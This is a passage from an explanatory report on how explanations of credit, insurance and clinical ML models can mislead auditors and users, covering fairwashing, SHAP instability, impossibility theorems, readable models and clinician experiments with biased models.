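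Suppose the bank's sample has three well-paid and three badly paid elves, and two well-paid and two badly paid ogres. Asking about salary gives 0.24 and asking about species gives 0.30, so salary comes first. With two more well-paid ogres, the figures would be 0.29 and 0.25, and species would come first. In this example, salary comes first whenever the sample has fewer well-paid ogres than badly paid elves. If the regulator looks only at the first question, the bank can hide the discrimination by leaving out some well-paid ogres. This also raises the misleading tree's fidelity on the sample, because the tree gets those cases wrong.

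Wilhelm and Zweig prove that a bank that never lends to ogres can place the question about species as far down its decision tree as it likes. The question is even easier to hide when the bank discriminates against only some ogres.

Even a provider with no control over the sample can choose among surrogates. *Fairwashing* (2019) introduced LaundryML, an algorithm that searches for simple models that match a biased one closely but look fairer. In a follow-up, *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021), Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues built surrogates that showed less than half of the original model's unfairness. They still agreed with the original on more than 92% of cases in the Adult data, 96% in a bank's marketing data, 81% in COMPAS and 90% in Taiwanese credit card data.

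The credit card result is less alarming than it looks because the original models' gaps between men and women were at most four percentage points, which left little to hide. COMPAS is a harder test because the racial gaps were between 14 and 31 points, depending on the model and the measure of fairness, and agreement was also lowest there. But Aïvodji and colleagues found that fidelity stayed about as high on people the surrogate had not been built to explain, and even on other models. An auditor therefore can't rely on new cases to expose a misleading surrogate.

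Some understatement of bias is unavoidable even when the provider is honest, as Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues (2022), in *Washing The Unwashable*, proved. Let $p_0$ and $p_1$ be the shares of two groups that the original model approves. Let $T$ be the share of those approvals that the surrogate reproduces, and $F$ the share of refusals that it wrongly turns into approvals. If $T$ and $F$ are the same for both groups, the gap in the surrogate's approvals is

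$$(T-F)(p_0-p_1).$$

For any imperfect surrogate, $T-F$ is less than 1, so its gap is smaller than the original model's. Suppose a model approves 60% of men and 40% of women, and the surrogate reproduces 90% of the model's approvals and 90% of its refusals in each group. The surrogate then approves 58% of men and 42% of women, reducing the gap from 20 points to 16. The proof means that nobody can eliminate fairwashing while the original model is unfair and the surrogate is imperfect.

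Deliberate fairwashing can still be detected, because a surrogate that closes the gap has to approve extra women and refuse extra men, which makes its errors differ between the groups. FRAUD-Detect, a test by Shamsabadi and colleagues, measures this difference and flags the surrogate if it exceeds a threshold. In one COMPAS experiment, the original model had a gap of 21 points. With a threshold of 0.2, a firm that knew about the test could present a surrogate with no gap at all without being flagged. With a threshold of 0.1, the smallest gap it could show was 11 points. A strict threshold therefore limits the deception, but surrogates made in good faith also have somewhat uneven errors, so a very strict threshold would flag some honest firms.

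Like AXE, FRAUD-Detect needs data that would already let an auditor find the bias by counting decisions, so it is mainly useful for showing that a firm has doctored its explanation.

### Plots that average a pattern away

Insurers often explain models with partial dependence plots, which show how the average prediction changes with one feature. To plot age, the software sets every customer's age to 20, leaves their other details alone and averages the model's predictions, then repeats this for 21, 22 and so on. For $n$ customers, the height of the line at age $a$ is

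$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(a, z_i),$$

where $f$ is the model and $z_i$ is everything about customer $i$ except age. A flat line suggests that age does not matter.

The line can also be flat because opposite effects cancel out. Suppose an insurer charges young men £200 more than older men and young women £200 less than older women. If it insures equal numbers of men and women, the plot for age will be flat, and every value on it will be correct. The insurer could file that plot and withhold the separate ones for men and women.

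Xin, Hooker and Huang (2024), in *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning*, got flat plots by altering the model, as Slack and colleagues had done with LIME and SHAP. When the software sets a 60-year-old's age to 20, the record may still show forty years of driving. Their altered model detects such unrealistic records and gives them whatever predictions bring the average to the desired level. Suppose that level is 10 claims per 100 drivers, and that at age 20 the model predicts an average of 15 for the 60% of records that are realistic. It then predicts 2.5 for the other 40%, since 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 2.5 = 10.

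Altering the model made the plots for driver's age and vehicle value look neutral in a French dataset of about 100,000 motor insurance records, while nearly all predictions for real customers stayed the same. It also worked for age and race on the COMPAS dataset. In simulated data with only weakly related features, the altered model kept 92% of the original predictions.

These plots matter because the association of US state insurance regulators, in its guidance, expects insurers to supply interpretability plots when they file prices based on tree models. Xin and colleagues advise against using partial dependence plots as evidence that a model is fair. They found that drawing a separate line for every customer helped reveal the alteration, but only if the plot showed all the lines. Summary lines at the 10th and 90th percentiles revealed much less. Separate lines would also expose effects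 that cancel out.

In a 2026 article for the Wharton School, Huang and Hooker use the term "interpretability arbitrage" for satisfying regulators with a reassuring plot while leaving the model's decisions unchanged. They urge executives to examine the model's outputs for real groups of customers, such as age bands. That check works whether the insurer altered the model or only chose a convenient plot.

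### Fixing the method in advance, or letting the auditor run it

Hinns and colleagues conclude that preventing cherry-picking is more promising than detecting it. They want providers to disclose every setting, seed and limit on computing effort, and suggest that each industry agree on standard methods and ranking rules. If a method is random, a policy should fix the seeds in advance or require results from several seeds.

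Registering the explanation procedure in advance would stop a bank from rerunning a tool for each applicant until it produced an explanation the bank liked. But a bank that writes its own procedure could try twenty versions on last year's refusals and register the one whose explanations never mention postcode. An auditor could reproduce every explanation and still not know about the other nineteen versions. The safeguard is much stronger if the regulator chooses the method and draws the random seeds after the bank has submitted its model.

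A fixed method can also repeatedly give a misleading explanation. Hwang and colleagues replaced SHAP's background data with a small set of typical records found by the K-Means algorithm. The results barely changed between runs, but they often differed from those based on the full data. For a decision tree on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, the top three reasons differed from the full-data result in 89% of comparisons, against 6% with ordinary random samples.

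They recommend reporting the range of results over several runs. For the German applicant whose explanation was unstable, such a report would show that savings ranked anywhere from first to fourth and the number of existing loans anywhere from second to eleventh. This would be fairer than a single chart, but less useful to an applicant who wants to know what to change. Repeated runs would also be slow, since a single run for 9,000 borrowers took about 24 hours on a powerful graphics processor.

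If the auditor runs the tool herself, the provider no longer chooses what she sees. She can change the postcode and nothing else on every refused application, and count how many the model would then approve. She can also build her own surrogate from a sample she trusts.

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, tested how much an auditor can find this way. They trained eight models to predict death or disability after a stroke and made 24 copies with one planted flaw each, such as underestimating the risk for a group of patients. The auditor, the language model GPT-6 Astra, could send patient records to each model and see only the predictions. It wasn't told that anyone had planted flaws. It examined each model three times and found the flaw in 69 of 72 attempts on the flawed copies. A conventional program found all 24 flaws, but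 the people who wrote it knew what kinds of flaw to look for.

The planted flaws were large. The one for patient groups, for example, lowered a 50% risk to 27%. GPT-6 Astra also reported many other problems. Liu and Yang could check 1,089 reports, and 60% of them failed the test they had set in advance. Most of the failed reports described real but small irregularities, but 15% of the 1,089 described something that was not in the model. An auditor working this way would need to check each report before accusing anyone.

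The surrogates that GPT-6 Astra wrote matched the models very closely, but they had a median of 128 terms, too many for most people to read as an explanation. The experiment also assumed that the models did not detect the auditor's queries and answer them differently.

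## A simulation by Bank of England staff in which honest explanations were wrong

Explanations can mislead an auditor even when nobody has tampered with the model or chosen a chart because it looks favourable. In *Explainability in machine learning* (June 2026), Cickovic and Serafino tested four common explanation methods on artificial data for which they had written the true rule. Both work in the Bank of England's Model Review and Development Division, and they published the results on the Bank's staff blog, where posts give the writers' own views rather than the Bank's.

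Cickovic and Serafino generated two datasets, each with 50,000 rows and 50 features. In both, the outcome was a weighted sum of the features plus random noise, so the weights gave the correct order of importance. In one dataset the features were independent. In the other they were correlated: some tended to rise and fall together, as loan amount and monthly repayment do, or to move in opposite directions. The strength of a correlation runs from 0 to 1. The median pair had a strength of about 0.20, and a smaller number of pairs were more strongly correlated. Cickovic and Serafino regard this pattern as typical of credit and economic data.

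On each dataset, the staff trained a linear regression, a neural network, a random forest and a gradient boosting model; the last two combine many decision trees. They explained every model with SHAP, LIME, partial dependence plots and permutation importance, which shuffles one feature's values and measures how much accuracy the model loses. Then they compared each method's ranking of the features with the true ranking, and repeated the exercise 500 times.

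Their measure of agreement was Spearman's coefficient,

$$1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $n$ is the number of features and $d_i$ is how many places feature $i$ is from its correct position. It is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. If the most important of ten features drops to last place and the other nine each move up one, the coefficient is 0.45.

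With independent features, agreement was close to 1 for all four methods. With correlated features, the median typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and some runs gave negative values. In many runs, one of the three most important features fell far down the ranking or out of the top ten, while features with little or no true weight rose to the top. An auditor has one dataset rather than 500, so she could not tell whether hers was one of the bad runs.

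The simulation has a weakness as a test of whether explanations reveal how a model decides. Cickovic and Serafino compared the explanations with the rule that generated the data, which may differ from the rule that a model learned. When two features are related, a random forest may rely on the wrong one, and an explanation that faithfully reported this would be counted as an error.

Linear regression shows why the distinction matters. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, give the SHAP value of a feature in a linear model as

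$$\phi_i = \beta_i(x_i - \mu_i),$$

where $\beta_i$ is the feature's weight, $x_i$ its value for this person and $\mu_i$ its average. This holds for the common shortcut that fills blanks as if the features were independent. Correlation does not appear in the formula. If the regression had learned the true weights, SHAP would rank equally variable features correctly, however closely related they were. The simulation is therefore good evidence that a SHAP chart can be a poor guide to what drives loan defaults, and weaker evidence that the chart misdescribes the model.

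### Three models that always agree

Suppose a bank records each applicant's income twice, once from the application form ($x_1$) and once from payslips ($x_2$), and the two figures have always matched. One model outputs $x_1$, another outputs $x_2$, and a third outputs their average. If both figures for an applicant are 2, on a scale where the average income is 0, all three models give her a score of 2. The table lists the form's attribution first and the payslips' second.

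| Model | SHAP with the shortcut | Conditional SHAP | Score if the form gives 2 and the payslips 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | (2, 0) | (1, 1) | 2 |
| $x_2$ | (0, 2) | (1, 1) | 0 |
| Average of both | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 1 |

The shortcut follows each model's formula. Conditional SHAP instead uses the average score of people who share the known value, and here each income figure can be worked out from the other. Whichever figure comes first in the order gets the full 2 and the other gets nothing, so each averages 1 across all orders.

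The shortcut has not made a mistake, because the three models do differ, as the last column shows. A validator should care about the difference. If applicants start to exaggerate on the form, the exaggeration will affect their scores under the first model but not the second. However, all three models have given each past applicant the same score, so a validator can't learn anything about how the bank has treated people so far from the choice between (2, 0) and (0, 2).

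The training data also cannot show which of the two features predicts repayment, so an algorithm that relies on one of them does so by chance or because of a built-in tendency. If an explanation of the algorithm is then compared with the true rule, its score depends on whether the algorithm happened to pick the right feature. This problem is smaller when the features are less correlated, because enough data can then separate their effects.

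Chen and colleagues argue that the right version of SHAP depends on its purpose. They trained a linear model on loans from the lending site LendingClub, then set each applicant's highest-ranked features to their average values, one at a time. The predicted risk of default fell much further when the shortcut ranked the features than when the conditional version did. This result was nearly guaranteed, because in a linear model the shortcut's attribution for a feature is exactly the change this test measures.

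Their other test used gene activity in leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. Conditional SHAP found more of the 40 than the usual shortcut did. The Bank staff were also looking for the rule behind the data in their simulation, so conditional SHAP might have done better there too. Cickovic and Serafino do not say which version they ran.

Specialists still disagree about the default. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes some researchers who recommend the shortcut for almost every use and others who reject it for risk management because it runs the model on combinations of values that never occur.

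### What an attribution cannot tell an auditor

Some problems would remain even if the features were independent. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that SHAP and similar methods can do no better than guessing at some simple questions about a model, such as whether a somewhat higher income would raise an applicant's score, or whether the model responds to a particular feature at all.

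The theorem covers attribution methods that are both "complete" and "linear". A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output. It is linear if a feature's attribution depends only on that feature's own function when the model adds together a separate function of each feature. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, a method for neural networks.

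Three further conditions apply. The model must come from a flexible family, such as neural networks of reasonable size. The feature must be continuous or at least take many values, and the background data must include values outside the range the auditor is asking about. The auditor must rely on the attribution alone.

Suppose she uses it to decide between two hypotheses, such as "the score rises with income" and "the score falls with income". Her sensitivity is her chance of recognising one kind of model, and her specificity is her chance of recognising the other, each taken for the hardest model of its kind. The theorem states that

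$$\text{specificity} \leq 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

A coin toss does equally well, with 0.5 for both.

A model with one input shows how this can happen. Suppose that equal numbers of applicants earn £20,000, £30,000 and £40,000.

| Income | Score from model A | Score from model B |
|---|---|---|
| £20,000 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| £30,000 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| £40,000 | 0.9 | 0.2 |

Both models have an average score of 0.5 and give 0.4 to an applicant who earns £30,000, so SHAP attributes −0.1 to her income in each case. If she earned £10,000 more, her score would more than double under model A and halve under model B. The attribution compares her with the average applicant, but she wants to know how her score would change if her income changed.

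The theorem describes the worst case. A bank that forces its scores to rise with income has ruled out model B, and attributions do identify how linear models behave. The theorem shows that an attribution guarantees nothing without such knowledge of the model, but not how often attributions mislead people in practice.

Bilodeau and colleagues tested explanation methods on ordinary neural networks, using five tabular datasets, including one on credit approval, and three image datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and other methods that look only at small changes around one case sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but they also failed often. On images, every method did about as well as guessing. These failures suggest that the theorem matters in practice.

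SHAP can answer the narrower question of whether a feature can be discarded, if analysts change their procedure. They often average SHAP values over many people and discard features with an average near zero. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, proved that a feature can have a SHAP value of zero for every realistic record and still affect the model. But if the analyst first shuffles each column of the data separately, a small average justifies discarding the feature. Shuffling breaks the links between columns, so the average also covers unusual combinations of values for which the model might use the feature.

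### Why related features have no lasting order

A second impossibility result concerns rankings, which many readers take from a SHAP chart. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that no ranking of collinear (strongly correlated) features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A faithful ranking follows the order of importance in the model. A stable ranking stays the same whichever model training produces. A complete ranking orders every pair of features, a sense of "complete" unrelated to attributions adding up.

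The two income figures show why. Suppose the bank trains a model and gets $x_1$, then retrains it and gets $x_2$. A faithful ranking puts the form first for one model and the payslips first for the other, so it is not stable. A ranking that calls the two figures equal is stable but leaves their order undecided. The general proof is almost as short and assumes only that training can produce models that put two related features in opposite orders. Caraker and colleagues checked the proof by computer.

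They also measured how often such reversals happen. They trained 20 gradient-boosting models on each of 77 public datasets, changing only the random seed. In 52 of the datasets, at least one pair of correlated features changed order in more than a tenth of the models. The share was much higher for datasets with 20 or more features.

Two correlated features change order often only if they also matter about equally. In a breast cancer dataset, two measures of tumour size with a correlation of 0.98 changed order in 48% of comparisons between models. Another pair, with a correlation of 0.82, changed order in only 2% because one feature was clearly more important. In data on 32,581 Lending Club loans, Caraker and colleagues found no unstable pairs of features, although three pairs were correlated.

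The theorem matters less to an auditor examining one fixed model, because she doesn't need an explanation that also fits models the bank never used and loses nothing by giving up stability. It matters more if the bank retrains the model every few months, or if someone reads the ranking as a fact about borrowers.

### Grouping features and averaging over models

Cickovic and Serafino suggest sorting related features into groups, such as credit behaviour or socioeconomic status, and reporting one attribution for each group. This works for the two income figures, whose attributions add up to 2 in all three models. But if a group combined income with a score for the applicant's postcode, the total would not show which of them the model used, and an auditor may want to know that.

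The groups can also be hard to define, because there may be no natural boundaries between them when most features are weakly related to many others, as in the simulation. Cickovic and Serafino accept that defining the groups could become a research task in itself, and that few machine learning teams organise their data this way.

Caraker and colleagues propose training about 25 models that differ only in their random seeds and averaging the size of each feature's SHAP values. In synthetic data, this reduced how often related features changed order, from 16–19% of comparisons to 3–4%. It helped much less with the two measures of tumour size, which still changed order in 30% of comparisons.

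The averaged explanation describes what models of this kind tend to learn. If the bank's own model uses only the form, its SHAP values are (2, 0), while an even mixture of the first two models gives (1, 1). An auditor who relied on the average would wrongly conclude that the bank's model used the payslips. Caraker and colleagues accept this limit and advise people debugging a deployed model to look at its own SHAP values alongside the average, with a warning that the order is unstable.

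### Conditional and causal SHAP

Conditional SHAP takes correlations into account. In the table above, it gave all three models the same explanation, but only because the two figures matched exactly. If their correlation is 0.9 and both follow a bell curve with the same spread, the model $x_1$ gets attributions of (1.1, 0.9) and the model $x_2$ gets (0.9, 1.1). These are closer together than under the shortcut, but the two models still have different leading features. Caraker and colleagues proved that their result also applies to conditional SHAP when the related features have equal causal effects and similar causal roles.

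Conditional SHAP can also credit features that the model does not use, like the postcode in the earlier loan example. Chen and colleagues trained a model that used age, income, blood pressure and waist size to predict deaths among 25,535 people. Body mass index was not an input, but it received part of the credit because it is related to waist size. This would mislead a developer repairing the model, but it could help an auditor who suspects that a model is using a substitute for a forbidden feature. Cickovic and Serafino mention the 2019 Apple Card case, in which women appeared to receive lower credit limits than similar men although gender was not an input.

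The amount of computation is another obstacle. Cickovic and Serafino consider conditional SHAP impractical for routine use because it requires an estimate of how all the features vary together. That objection is now weaker for small models. In *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, Olsen and Christensen (2026) used TabPFN, a neural network that can make predictions from a new table without further training. For a dataset with eight features, it reduced the computing time from about 12 hours to 4 minutes, although the two times were measured on different kinds of processor.

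With 14 features, explaining a model's outputs for 162 people still took about three days, or 11 hours with a faster setting that was almost as accurate. An exact calculation for the 50 features in the Bank staff's simulation remains infeasible.

Causal SHAP replaces correlations with a diagram of which features influence which others. It could distinguish a pay rise that comes with a new job from one that does not. Cickovic and Serafino point out that most projects have no such diagram. If there were one, an auditor would have to trust whoever drew it.

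### Asking the model directly

Cickovic and Serafino recommend changing the inputs and observing what the model does, as do Bilodeau and colleagues. An applicant needs only one query to find out whether £40,000 would have been enough, and the answer distinguishes model A from model B.

Bilodeau and colleagues calculated how many queries an auditor needs to find out whether a model responds to a feature. Let $\delta$ be the largest change in the feature that she considers, $\varepsilon$ the smallest change in output that matters to her, and $L$ the fastest rate at which the output can change. If she tries $n$ random values, her chance of detecting a response is at least

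$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n,$$

and she never raises a false alarm. Suppose she wants to know whether a 5% change in the feature can move the output by 1%, and $L$ is 1. Five queries then give her a 92% chance of finding out. The number grows very quickly if she varies several features together, and reaches about 20,000 for ten.

Correlated features complicate these queries too, because the auditor must decide which inputs to change together. If she raises the income on the form but not on the payslips, the output of the model $x_1$ changes and that of the model $x_2$ does not. If she raises both, the two outputs change identically. Changing one figure reveals the formula, while changing both shows what would happen to a real person who got a pay rise. A SHAP calculation involves the same choice, but with queries the auditor can see the choice and vary it.

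An auditor also has to know what to check, and 50 features make 1,225 pairs. An attribution can still be a quick way to choose where to look, provided she then tests her suspicion on the model itself.

### Models simple enough to read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, wants to avoid the problem by using models that people can read. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she argues for using such models for decisions in areas such as health care and criminal justice, and says that attempts to explain black boxes are likely to perpetuate bad practice. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) goes further, expressing doubt that any high-stakes decision requires a black box.

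In recent tests, one type of readable model, the explainable boosting machine, was about as accurate as leading black boxes, contrary to the usual objection that readable models are less accurate. This type adds up a separate curve for each feature and sometimes a few terms for pairs of features. Anyone can plot the curves, and together they are the complete model. In a comparison on 40 datasets, *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) reports an average accuracy score of 0.919 for this type and 0.917 for each of two leading black boxes. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) reports similarly close scores in heart disease screening, 0.843 for this type and 0.844 for the best black box.

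More compact models sometimes do much worse. *XNNTab* (2025) compared models on seven datasets. Logistic regression scored 0.70 on one dataset where the black box XGBoost scored 0.72, but 0.36 on another where XGBoost scored 0.97. A decision tree scored 0.93 on that second dataset, so most of the gap came from choosing an unsuitable simple model. The case for readable models is strong for tables of data such as loan applications, as long as the developer tries several types. It is strongest for models with a curve for every feature, though these take longer to read than a short decision tree.

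Using a readable model does not make correlated features easier to rank. The models $x_1$, $x_2$ and their average are about as readable as a model can be, but the data give no reason to prefer one. Some simple models even make the choice between features look clearer than it is. Lasso, a form of regression that drops features that add little to its predictions, tends to keep one of a correlated group and give the others a weight of exactly zero. If a bank retrained such a model, payslips could replace the application form as the only measure of income.

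An auditor could at least see from the formula that the old model used the figure from the form and the new one uses the figure from payslips, without having to choose a version of SHAP or a set of background data. She would still need evidence from outside the model to decide which figure the bank should use.

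## Hospital clinicians shown a biased model with explanations

An accurate explanation is useful only if its reader acts on what it reveals. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether clinicians would do so with deliberately biased models. The explanations were heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that most influenced a model's output. The biased models' heatmaps highlighted parts of the chest X-ray unrelated to the disease, but clinicians still did much worse with these models than on their own.

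The result matters for regulation because, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make the logic of medical AI as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it.

### How much accuracy the clinicians lost

Between April 2022 and January 2023, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states took part in an online survey. It contained nine short case descriptions, called vignettes, of patients with acute respiratory failure. Each gave the patient's symptoms, examination, laboratory results and chest X-ray. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had caused the respiratory failure.

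Jabbour and colleagues showed clinicians nine vignettes. They randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heatmaps with a model's predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone. Two vignettes came without AI, and the clinicians were right on these 73.0% of the time. Three came with predictions from a standard model, three with predictions from a biased one, and the ninth with advice from a hypothetical colleague.

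One biased model assigned patients aged 80 or older a high likelihood of pneumonia. The researchers had trained it to predict age and presented its output to clinicians as a prediction of pneumonia. Its heatmaps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, and areas outside the lungs.

The table gives the change in accuracy from the 73.0% baseline in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

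| Model | Predictions alone | Predictions and heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

Each clinician made nine judgements with a biased model, three for each patient, so a fall of 11.3 points is about one extra mistake per clinician. The Hospitalist reported that most of the fall was in specificity, so clinicians were worse at ruling out diseases the patient did not have.

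With the biased models, clinicians who saw heatmaps were 2.3 points more accurate than those who did not. The confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so the heatmaps may have done slight harm or prevented more than half of the accuracy loss the models caused. Jabbour and colleagues conclude that the explanations did not mitigate the harm, which is a little stronger than the interval allows. But even an improvement of 7.2 points would have left clinicians less accurate than they were without AI.

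### Why the clue went unused

Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team thought the heatmaps were obvious and expected clinicians to stop relying on the biased predictions. She suggested to the University of Michigan that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it means.

To recognise the problem from a heatmap, a clinician has to notice the colour over the collarbones, know that a model for detecting pneumonia should rely on the lungs, and conclude that the model is using something else and its prediction is therefore worthless for this patient. The heatmap helps only with the first step, because it shows which part of the image the model used but not how it used it. She could just as easily assume that the heatmap is imprecise, or that the model has detected a sign of disease that people can't see.

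*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* describes an experiment in which 19 intensive care doctors made prescribing decisions in a simulation before and after seeing an AI recommendation. They looked more at unsafe recommendations than at safe ones, but they did not look appreciably more at the explanations beside the unsafe ones. How useful they said the explanations were did not correlate with how much they looked at them. The sample is small, but the results suggest that doctors who sense a problem with a recommendation don't turn to the explanation to resolve it.

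The clinicians' task probably made the bias harder to notice. They had to diagnose one patient at a time and saw only three cases with biased predictions, too few to make a pattern easy to see. By contrast, the students who spotted the snow behind the wolves in the experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues had been asked to judge the model, and they saw ten of its predictions together.

People who set out to examine a model have found similar flaws. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care from a large set of hospital records. Closer examination showed that it treated a priest's visit as a strong sign of imminent death. Anyone reading that in a list of features would see the problem, without the interpretation that a patch of colour over a collarbone requires.

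Jabbour's participants were younger than average, and clinicians in other roles might have understood the heatmaps better. The survey also left out much of what happens on a ward, where a doctor can order another test or ask a colleague.

### Earlier tests with shortcuts that users did not suspect

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but has no real connection to it, like the snow. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) had already asked whether explanations expose a shortcut when the user does not know what to look for. They trained models on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, after adding a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to every training image of one class. In one dataset, the tag appeared on the hand X-rays of all children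 who had not reached puberty.

To confirm that a model relied on the mark, they added it to images that the model had put in other classes and counted how many switched to the marked class. They called a model flawed if more than 85% switched, and sound if fewer than 10% did for each of the marks.

The researchers then compared heatmaps using a measure of visual similarity, which is close to 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones. When hand X-rays carried the tag, the flawed model's heatmaps scored between 0.65 and 0.81 against an ideal heatmap that highlighted only the tag. A user who suspected the tag could therefore confirm that the model relied on it. But heatmaps from the sound model, which ignored the tag, scored between 0.46 and 0.61 on the same test, so a user could easily have concluded that it relied on the tag too.

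Someone who doesn't suspect that the model relies on the tag will probably look at ordinary X-rays without one. On these, the heatmaps of the flawed and sound models had a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the four methods, and 0.75 for the other. On the scale Adebayo and colleagues use, scores below 0.4 indicate only weak similarity, so three of the methods did produce different heatmaps for the two models. They nevertheless take the results as evidence that heatmaps do not reveal an unknown shortcut. In practice, a user would have difficulty spotting the difference, because they normally have one model and no sound copy to compare it with.

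The blurred background was even harder to detect, because no heatmap method showed it reliably, even to someone who knew about it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposed a score that works for all types of explanation and argued, more optimistically, that some of them may detect unknown shortcuts.

Adebayo and colleagues also ran an experiment with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned some of them about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median ratings.

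| Explanation | Flawed model, no warning | Flawed model, warning | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Heatmap | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Concept scores | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, explanations lowered the rating of the flawed model from 4 to 3. That helped somewhat, but a 3 means undecided and might not stop anyone from using the model. Only people who had both a warning and concept scores tended to reject it. Concept scores measure how much a model depends on an idea the user specifies, such as "hospital tag", so somebody has to think of the tag first. Ratings from people shown heatmaps were the same with and without a warning, which suggests that telling Jabbour's clinicians about possible bias might not have been enough.

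### Two experiments in which heatmaps helped

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) provides the strongest evidence for heatmaps. In its medical experiment, 113 US radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which showed at least one lesion. Every radiologist saw an AI model's score, and a randomly chosen group also saw heatmaps. In its factory experiment, 48 Siemens workers in Switzerland inspected 200 images of circuit boards, 28 of them defective, with either the score alone or the score and heatmaps.

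Senoner and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of normal images and the share of abnormal images that people judge correctly.

| Measure | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, with heatmap | Workers, score only | Workers, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 79.1% | 83.8% | 88.6% | 96.3% |
| Correct AI outputs accepted | 72.4% | 82.1% | 93.5% | 98.6% |
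| Wrong AI outputs overruled | 57.7% | 50.8% | 86.4% | 96.9% |

The radiologists improved by 4.7 points (confidence interval 1.1 to 8.3). Both groups of radiologists found 90.4% of the lesions, so the whole gain came from X-rays without lesions. The reported figures imply that false alarms on these X-rays fell from about 32% to 23%. This helps patients, because a false alarm can lead to an unnecessary CT scan. Heatmaps did not slow anyone down in either experiment.

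The factory workers also became better at catching the AI's mistakes, while the radiologists seem to have become worse. The improvement among factory workers was statistically significant, but Senoner and colleagues report no such test for the decline among radiologists. Neither result is very secure, because the AI made so few mistakes that a single unusual image could change either one a lot. Its reported detection rates imply that it was wrong on only five of the 50 X-rays and five of the 200 circuit boards.

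### How accuracy can rise when error detection does not

When there are only two possible answers, a person who receives AI advice can be right by accepting correct advice or by rejecting wrong advice. If $p$ is the share of advice that is correct, $a$ the share of correct advice that people accept, and $r$ the share of wrong advice that they reject, their accuracy is

$$p\,a + (1-p)\,r.$$

When a model is usually right, $a$ affects people's accuracy much more than $r$ does. An explanation that makes people more willing to agree with the model will then raise their accuracy, even if they are no better at noticing its errors.

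*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) shows this pattern in an experiment that asked 240 people in Germany and Austria whether the prices of used cars were reasonable. The participants had some experience of buying or evaluating cars but were not car traders. They all saw photographs and specifications, along with advice from the language model GPT-5.1, and half also saw a written explanation. The researchers chose the cars so that the advice was right 75% of the time, judged against three car experts' opinions.

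Explanations increased acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. Rejection of wrong advice fell from 40.0% to 37.7%, a change that could be due to chance. Under the formula, accuracy rises from 62.4% to 65.4%. If the advice had been right only 25% of the time and people had behaved the same way, accuracy would have fallen from 47.5% to 46.9%.

Everyone in this experiment would have done better by accepting all of the advice, which was right 75% of the time. Participants overruled correct advice about twice as often as wrong advice, so agreeing more often was bound to help. The experiment included too little wrong advice to rule out that explanations made participants modestly more or less likely to reject it, but it provides no evidence that explanations helped them tell good advice from bad.

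Mishra and colleagues also showed some participants what the AI had concluded from the photographs alone and from the specifications alone. This detail reduced rejection of wrong advice from 41.9% to 35.8%. People were more inclined to accept the advice when the two conclusions agreed, although the researchers had made the advice equally likely to be right whether or not they agreed. Conflicting conclusions barely changed people's decisions.

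### Step-by-step explanations for radiologists

Language models can give doctors reasons in words, which should be easier to check than a heatmap. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested such explanations with 101 US radiologists and 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. One group worked without AI. The others received a diagnosis from GPT-4, which newer models have long since surpassed, in one of three formats: a plain answer, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with short justifications, or step-by-step reasoning.

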